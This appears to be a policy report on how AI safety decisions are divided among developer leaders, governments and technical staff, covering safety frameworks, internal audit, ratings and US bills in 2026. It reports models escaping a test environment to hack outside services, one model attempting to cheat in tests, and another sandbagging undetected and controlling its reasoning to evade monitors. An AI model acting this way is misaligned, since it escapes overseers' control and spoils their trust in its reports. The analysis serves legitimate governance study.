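# Who decides on AI safety work: dividing goals, resources and execution among company leaders, governments and technical staff

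## Three decisions about safety work and the people who make them

AI safety work is the research, testing and engineering that keeps AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm can come from people who misuse a system, or from the system itself if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, a fault researchers call misalignment. A handful of companies, called developers here, do most of this work on the most capable general-purpose models, because they train those models and few outsiders see them before release. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

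Every piece of safety work involves three decisions, about goals, resources and execution. The goal is the level of risk considered acceptable. The resources are the compute (the processing power that trains and runs models), staff time and calendar time devoted to reaching that level. Execution covers which research to do and which safeguards to build. The decisions constrain one another. A strict risk limit does little without the resources for tests that would reveal a breach, and a generous budget can go to methods that don't work.

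### Leadership, home government and technical staff

A developer's leadership is its chief executive, senior managers and board of directors. They see test results alongside the company's finances and launch schedule. They can enforce nearly anything inside the company because they approve budgets, hire and dismiss staff, and decide whether to release a model, but they have no control over rivals. Their motives are mixed, since OpenAI and Anthropic both profess a public mission and both need investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* called the biggest initial offering in history. Law can shift the balance a little. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in safety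 and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

The home government, meaning the government of the country where the developer is based, knows some things that companies don't. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. The government knows less about the models themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, observes that companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. A government also has more than one goal. The White House fact sheet on a June 2026 executive order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists both stronger cyber defence and continued American leadership in AI. The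 government's distinctive power is to bind every developer in the country at once, though it cannot bind those abroad.

Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build, test and safeguard the models. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist writing in early 2025 argued that staff know best which fixes would help and which would backfire, that they have less reason than executives to maximise the share price, and that their scarcity gives them leverage. One technologist had told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That figure is one person's guess, and the claim about motives rests on conversations at several companies, not a survey. Many employees also own stock, which gives them a reason to care about the share price. The article concedes that leaders control the budgets and that probably no employee can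 stop a release alone. But staff can refuse, object or leave, so they may have a good deal of real authority (effective control over what happens) with little formal authority (the right to decide).

### Safety frameworks

Developers write down part of this division of labour in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior employees, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, and leadership approves or rejects them. A board committee oversees the result.

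Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a similar chain of decisions. Internal experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models impose the risk anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve. The officer also oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy doesn't specify an amount. Staff can report breaches anonymously.

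In both companies, then, leadership decides with advice from experts, and neither framework gives a formula for that decision. Under OpenAI's legally required document, an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses counts as severe harm, but the company must still judge how probable such an incident may be before it has to stop.

### One worrying test result

OpenAI made all three decisions, largely in public, in August 2026. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI was still tightening its research systems when it got the test results for Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the hack. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced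 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

**OpenAI decided at each step what risk was tolerable.** It had written the threshold, and its practice is to assume that a model has crossed a threshold if tests cannot rule that out. It then tested Astra further. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but the answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI assembled 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened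 browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical and that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It had promised to work with government agencies and outside safety organisations on testing, but it made the decision under the framework itself.

**Who bore the burden of the delay?** OpenAI bore most of it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the newest models OpenAI meant to deploy. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no sum, and because the pause responded to both the hack and the Astra results, outsiders can't calculate the cost of responding to the Astra results alone.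 Automated monitoring also continues to take roughly 20% of the inference compute (used to run models rather than update them) that it monitors, which is a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute. Customers were affected too, because the safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work and OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

**Who chose the fix?** Technical staff were involved, though under the framework leadership signs off on the type and level of safeguards. The fixes included stronger isolation of test environments, training that raised Astra's refusal rate on a set of attempts to extract forbidden cyber help to 91.5%, from 59% for Sol, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions. A monitor's highest-priority alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them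 to pause the activity. They can therefore stop a training run or an evaluation, but this power does not extend to the release. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, records that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups.

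OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

### Four things nobody knows

Four separate factual uncertainties make it harder to divide these decisions among company leaders, governments and technical staff. People who agree about one uncertainty often disagree about another.

*How likely serious harm is.* The Astra tests measured what the model could do. The chance of harm also depends on who gets hold of the model, whether the safeguards hold, and whether the model misbehaves unprompted. The measure of ability is also incomplete, because better tools and prompts can later improve the same model's performance, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

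*Which safety methods work.* OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face hack, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This suggests that alignment training succeeded, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra had become harder to monitor. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and when testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. Weaker monitoring also makes the cheating result less certain, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well only for the test. OpenAI later added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Anthropic concedes that it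 cannot yet specify in detail which safeguards more capable models will need. Whoever sets a safety budget therefore cannot be sure how much safety the spending will produce.

*How close rivals are.* Lead time is how long a developer or a country could slow down before a rival overtook it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. He called this substantial in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", The Business Times reported. If the company has a three-month lead and its rival keeps going, a six-week delay removes nearly half of that lead. If the company is already behind, it has no lead to lose but falls further behind. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said of OpenAI's pause that slowing down voluntarily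 "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Anthropic's rules commit it to delaying a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. In other circumstances, it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

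*How fast capabilities will grow.* Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and one sign of it is a doubling of the rate of progress. In the policy's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain, so two years' progress in one would mean an 81-fold gain. A safeguard that takes six months to build might be ready in time at the slower pace but a model generation late at the faster one. Governments face a similar problem, which Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Rules made too early may entrench measures that don't work, while rules made too late leave society exposed.

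No group has the best view of all four. Technical staff are closest to the evidence on methods. Leadership probably knows most about domestic rivals, and intelligence agencies about foreign ones. Every group can only forecast the speed of future progress.

### Safety research and capability research

Capability research aims to make models more able, while safety research aims to make them less dangerous. The two often need the same compute and people, so the split between them is a resource decision. A larger training run is clearly capability research, and a study of whether a model can hide sabotage from its monitors is clearly safety research, but much other work is both.

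*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI's safety work also made a model usable. The company had given some employees a model trained to work on a problem for long stretches. When the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and gave users more control, then restored limited access. Reducing reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what the task intended, also serves both safety researchers, who worry about where the habit leads, and customers, who want the job done. Work on capabilities can help safety too. Skill at finding software flaws helps attackers, but OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Anyone measuring how much a developer spends on safety has to decide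 how to classify this kind of work.

### Who decides in the United States in December 2026

No federal statute sets how much risk from a frontier model is acceptable, and the bills that would let the government block a model have not passed. California's SB 53, which is in force, lets developers design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it, and gives public bodies some means of checking the disclosures. According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, the US administration nonetheless ordered Anthropic in June to restrict foreign access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and later lifted the order.

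Most federal arrangements are voluntary. Under the executive order of 2 June, developers can choose whether to give the government up to 30 days' early access to models above a classified threshold of cyber ability, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September, agreeing to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

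The administration also makes requests. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) was describing a wider practice of choosing which companies could use new models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British government testers until US systems were secure, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Companies may not feel free to decline such requests after watching the same administration issue a binding order.

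| Decision | Who makes it | Law or binding order | Voluntary | Informal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals:** how much risk is acceptable | Leadership, on advice from technical staff | California requires disclosure and leaves the limits to developers. Agreements with two states restrict what OpenAI's directors may weigh. Washington restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, then lifted the order. | Developers' own thresholds; early government access for up to 30 days | White House requests about who gets new models |
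| **Resources:** compute, staff and time | Leadership | No minimum | The accord calls for a checking team and an outside auditor, with no set budget | White House requests to stagger releases; the pace of rivals |
| **Execution:** research and safeguards | Technical staff, within what leadership approves | California requires developers to disclose their practices and leaves the choice of method to them | The accord's controls and outside evaluation | Staff who object or threaten to leave; the request to hold models back from British testers |

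## The case for leaving goals and budgets to company leadership

The argument for leadership is that executives have the information and authority to act quickly. They get test results before anyone outside the company, sometimes while a model is still training, and they approve the compute and assign the staff. They can stop a training run the same day they decide to. OpenAI's two-week pause in August needed no statute or hearing. A legislature would have had to learn of the problem, agree on a remedy and then order the company to carry it out.

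Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in posts on 14 September, which ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the world deserved confidence that American developers would act responsibly, but that they need not "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start providing it. Competition law might treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as collusion. He also explained why more decisions now arise inside the company. Early safety frameworks dealt mainly with finished models, but the task has shifted to making development itself safe. OpenAI therefore writes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system's risk is acceptable, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise capabilities significantly. An outsider would have to know about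 the run before it began to decide in the company's place whether the risk was acceptable.

On budgets, Altman conceded that safety cases and monitoring "have high costs" and would slow progress. He thought they were worth it, and added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

However, Altman does not want leaders to decide everything. In the same posts, he welcomes a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and asks for the government's help with international coordination, but he writes that "first we should do what we can ourselves". Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, grouped him with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as arguing that companies would pace AI safely on their own, which is a blunter claim than any in the posts. His remarks at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software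 company Salesforce, come closest to it. According to Inc. Russia, he was confident that developers could build AI without significant harm to society, and insisted that they should be free to improve their own models. Yet on 12 September he had publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow down, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

Huang holds the position without the qualifications. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said, as quoted in Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*. He thinks market forces are enough, and that companies should not release products unless they are confident the products are safe. If a company feels it is losing control, he thinks it should pause, fix the problem and carry on. At Dreamforce he called safety an engineering matter, not a legal one. Meta's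 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered a commercial reason to rely on the market. He argued that trust and alignment will set the best models apart, so any lab that neglects alignment "will fall behind".

The market argument works best for faults that buyers notice, because a customer who gets bad code can switch supplier. But the services that OpenAI's models hacked in July were not choosing between products, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing. Huang may not see this as a gap. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told CBS in September that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, and someone who believes that has little need for a rule about how much risk is acceptable. Nvidia also sells developers the chips they train on, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

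Altman's version is stronger because it depends on who can act soonest, not on whether customers punish carelessness. Leaders who control the compute can act, but who can overrule them partly determines whether they will.

### Who can overrule the leaders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members, none with a financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Trust can appoint and remove a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority, as time and funding milestones pass. So its main power is over who sits on the board. Anthropic must notify the Trust of actions that could significantly alter the corporation, but this doesn't let the Trust block them. The Trust can directly veto a model only under the Responsible Scaling Policy, in cases that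 rely heavily on the risk rivals already pose. Stockholders can change the arrangement by a supermajority vote, and the required majority rises as the Trust's powers phase in.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and can appoint and remove its directors. The Foundation came out of the October 2025 restructuring with shares worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the company's valuation reaches a set milestone. So unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation gains financially when the company does, although the money is for charitable work. One of its committees, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees safety practices across the group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the committee can inspect processes, review decisions and demand reports, and that the board can reverse a decision or order a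 different one. This gives directors real power to block decisions, but they use it after leadership has decided, and they have to know that there is something to reverse.

Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit company, with no trust or foundation above it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, described DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI ethics principles. DeepMind's safety framework mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates to the framework, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these bodies advise or oversee. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body, if any, could halt a release independently of executives. None of these assessments identifies who appoints the council's members or any decision the council can block.

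Even on a board with strong powers, outside directors work part-time and learn about the models mostly from the executives they oversee, who may tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI's directors reportedly had this complaint when they dismissed Altman in 2023.

### The three lines model

Other industries deal with the problem by separating the people who take risks from those who check them. Schuett recommends the commonest arrangement, known as the three lines model. At an AI developer it would work like this:

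1. The teams that build and release a model own its risks. They run the tests, install the safeguards and have to keep the risk within the company's limit.
2. A separate risk team helps and challenges them. It supplies expertise that the builders lack, monitors their work and objects if, for instance, a test is too easy.
3. Internal auditors check whether the builders and the risk team are doing their jobs. They take no part in core operations, and they report to the board, usually through its audit committee, instead of to the chief executive.

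Outside auditors and regulators can add another check. Most listed companies use the model, and it is especially popular in finance, though it has critics.

A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. In the Astra case, a risk officer might have told OpenAI's board that the new safeguards brought the model's risk within the company's limit. An auditor would have told the board whether the tests behind that conclusion could have detected a failure.

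### What internal auditors would do

Schuett wants developers to hire internal auditors because the staff who build a model often also test it during training, and they have reason to play down bad results. They may also never test for some dangerous capability. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and a test that looks only at behaviour can miss deception. Auditors could question the choice of tests, sit in when staff discuss the results, and try to predict later results from earlier ones to see how well the tests generalise. With enough technical skill, they could also look for deception themselves.

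Schuett applies the same reasoning to safety frameworks. A pause is extremely expensive, so whoever judges the safeguards has a strong incentive to find them adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to learn whether a company follows its own rules in substance or only as a formality. They could also hear complaints, for example from an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking in a model and whose research lead threatens dismissal for speaking up. An auditor doesn't report to that research lead and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditor works inside the company, sensitive details need not leave it.

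Schuett cites studies from outside frontier AI that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but the auditors in those studies had mature methods and standards to work from. No such methods existed for frontier AI, and no developer appeared to have an internal audit function for researchers to study. Few people know both AI and auditing. Internal audit could also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have added weeks or months.

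Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, took up the practical questions that Schuett had left open, starting with what to audit. Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls, monitoring and incident response) or the company's governance, meaning who decides and on what information. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, go out of date fastest and can delay a release. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid longest, but a company can pass one while its technical controls are failing. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but hackers exploited known flaws it had left unpatched. Combining all three audits costs more, but it lets auditors compare what the board believes with what the systems do.

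A company can use in-house auditors or hire an outside firm. An in-house team knows the company and keeps its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt its impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive material to do the job well and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consultancy. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal head of audit brings in specialists and controls how much each of them sees. Auditors who come from the company's own safety teams should wait before auditing controls they helped to design.

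Deciding how often to audit company leaders is harder, because the speed that makes them attractive as decision-makers also makes them hard to audit. The professional norm for high-risk areas is a yearly audit, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could be three releases behind. They suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent ones for the fastest-changing risks or after an incident, and continuous automated checks of technical systems. For surprises, they propose a rapid review lasting six to eight weeks. Even this is slow for the industry. OpenAI first announced its Astra results 27 days before the release, so a rapid review that began with the announcement would have finished after the release unless the board had delayed it.

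How useful an audit is depends on what the auditors can see. Policies, organisation charts and board minutes show what a company intends, and internal procedures show how it plans to do it. Only interviews and incident records can show whether staff follow those procedures. To vouch for a model, auditors also need technical material such as logs, test results and in some cases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are also what a thief would most want. One compromise is to limit access. OpenAI gave the evaluation group Apollo Research access to the internal reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited period and with a cap on the rate of use. If a company cannot allow even that much, Gomez and colleagues want its auditors to state that they can offer only limited assurance.

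### How outside raters score company governance

Few developers have written much of this into their rules. Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, rated twelve companies' safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

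The median governance score was 20%, and Anthropic scored highest at 49%. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit, while Microsoft had the top score of 50%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, its Responsible Scaling Officer. But the officer also approves training and release decisions, and the researchers could not tell whether the role is to make decisions or to challenge them. The three lines model gives those jobs to different people. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, so most developers could improve a good deal by adopting practices already in use.

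The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. It sent them evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, organised under 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded the areas they knew and chose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The table compares the five developers that appear in both exercises and have published frameworks.

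| Developer | Framework score, overall | Framework score, governance | Panel grade, overall | Panel grade, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

(The index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The underlying score is 2.28, just short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.)

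Anthropic ranked first in both exercises, but they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues rated documents, so a company with strict unpublished rules would score too low and one that ignores its published rules would score too high. They also rated Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. Three of the index's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing and only one concerns the company's structure, so Anthropic's B is weak evidence that the Trust could stop a launch. The index also reflects the institute's own views, since another part of it records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

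Both ratings show how much discretion leaders have kept, but not whether they have decided badly. OpenAI's framework scored 90% for having its Safety Advisory Group but only 50% for letting anyone challenge management, because leadership can decide without the group. The index recommends that OpenAI end leadership's power to override the group, and that DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit.

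### Whether leaders can capture their own auditors

An executive who can overrule an advisory group can probably wear down an auditor too. Schuett accepts that although auditors are independent on paper, senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and every audit function has to keep working at its independence. Schuett lists enough time, support from senior management, and prompt, honest answers from the teams being examined among the things good audits need. An executive at a developer might therefore get a gentle audit without asking for one, by limiting the auditors' access to these things.

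Schuett's first reply is to add checkers who depend less on management: external auditors, independent red teams (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and ethics boards. A chief executive would find it harder to pressure all of them, but someone has to coordinate their work, or the board may get reports with gaps between them. Adding outsiders helps only if they are free to report what they find. The Future of Life Institute's panel noted that OpenAI and DeepMind pay some of their external testers. All twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

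The other reply is that society should not rely on developers to adopt internal audit voluntarily. Schuett expects regulation to be necessary eventually and says it might make internal audit compulsory, as European rules do for banks. Leadership would lose little authority, because it would still set the risk limit and the budget, while the law would protect the directors' second source of information. But auditors check only whether a company keeps to its limits and whether its methods for measuring risk are sound. If leadership has set the limit too high, even an honest and fully independent audit will find that the company complies with it.

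## The case for governments setting limits and companies choosing the means

If a developer's leaders set the risk limit too high, someone outside the company needs the power to lower it. Supporters of government limits want the developer's home government to decide how much risk is acceptable and to enforce that limit. Developers would then choose the research and safeguards to stay within it.

The public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, while the developer collects the profit from an early release and can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose a pause costs a developer $10 billion and cuts by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would do $2 trillion of damage. The pause prevents $20 billion of expected damage to society. But if the company is worth $500 billion, its shareholders can lose only that much, so the pause saves them just $5 billion in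 expected losses, less than it costs. These figures are invented, but the gap exists whenever the possible damage exceeds the value of the company. Making the company pay compensation doesn't close the gap, because it can't pay for damage beyond the point of bankruptcy.

Competition adds to the problem. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in October that companies that put safety first risk falling behind, which makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Every developer might prefer that they all slow down, yet none wants to slow down alone. A government can impose the same delay on every domestic rival. (Anthropic's shares did rise 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported, so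 investors don't always punish caution. But one day's trading is weak evidence.)

One reason to leave the means to companies is that legislatures may lack the technical expertise to specify them. Rob Reich, a political philosopher who worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, gave an example in his 2025 talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. He said a legislature could easily require digital watermarks on AI output, but couldn't write the technical standard needed to enforce the law.

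### Amodei's proposal of 30 November

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that the government should test frontier models as it tests aircraft, and block or reverse the release of any that fail, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. He had previously asked for much less. He wrote that transparency laws and chip export controls were "not enough", but had seemed to be all that was politically possible. He thought the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had changed that.

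His essay of 30 November extends the idea from releases to what happens inside the company. It has five parts:

1. Developers assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, carry out mandatory tests.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each developer with "employee-like access".
4. A powerful new model waits 60 to 90 days before it may help to build its successors, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
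5. The government can block the training or deployment of a model that passes set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, because it gives people time to study a model before it speeds up development of the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law, with an exemption for safety work.

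Under this plan, the government would set the goals and control one resource, calendar time. Developers would keep control of their budgets and choose most of their methods. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that Amodei would let states pass stricter rules, and that companies following the rules would still be liable for harm they caused.

A law that covers only released products would miss some of the most worrying cases. The AI Kill Switch Act is a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack but would probably not have applied to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, while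 the hack began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

Anthropic had already given members of Congress its own draft bill, which is much narrower than the essay's proposal. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek the block, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. To stop Astra's release under such a law, the department would have had 27 days from OpenAI's first announcement to build and win a case. The draft would also override some state laws that Amodei's proposal would leave in place.

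Some critics think even the essay's proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, responded that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such systems first.

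### What the state laws and federal bills would decide

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe its purpose as generating evidence for later policy.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law that also requires outside audits. The California and New York laws both count a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring as a critical incident. A federal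 draft published in June omits this kind of deception, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but it also drops the requirement that actual harm occur.

That draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Developers of the largest models would have to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Transformer's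 *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. Developers would therefore continue to set their own limits unless the government intervened in an emergency.

The first versions would also have overridden state law. For this reason, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), judged the June draft harmful on balance, though the best federal framework yet proposed. As a concession, Trahan's outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand, but she has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

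Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than the FRONTIER Act by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Whoever grants approval would decide how much risk the public bears from each model.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer describes it as putting government evaluators inside companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and attributes neither measure to the other two federal proposals. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release one major model every 110 days, which would mean about five releases in that time.

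| Instrument | Goals | Resources | Execution | Evaluators inside companies? | Limit on pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (in force) | Developer | Developer | Developer, with disclosure to the public and the state | No | No |
| **RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Developer | Developer | Developer, with disclosure to the public and the state | No | No |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill) | Developer, until the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Developer | Developer, with review by licensed outsiders | No | Only by emergency suspension |
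| **MONITOR Act** (bill) | Federal regulator, through approval of each release | Developer, though approval may take time | Developer, subject to federal evaluation | No | Only by withholding approval |
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Federal regulator, which could block dangerous models | Developer, though the government could control timing | Developer, watched from inside | Yes, from the government | Yes |
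| **Amodei's outline** | Government, through capability thresholds | Developer, except for the compulsory wait | Developer, with mandatory tests | Yes, independent | Yes |

None of these would require a company to spend a particular share of its compute or payroll on safety. Limits may still raise spending indirectly, since a developer that can't release a model without better safeguards has a reason to pay for them.

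### How voluntary testing became a gate on releases in 2026

The federal government controlled models for much of 2026 without any such statute. In April, Anthropic held back Mythos because of its cyber abilities. On 4 May, The New York Times reported that the administration was considering early government access to new models. The next day, the Commerce Department's testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Emma Hatheway argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that the companies under review should not help design it.

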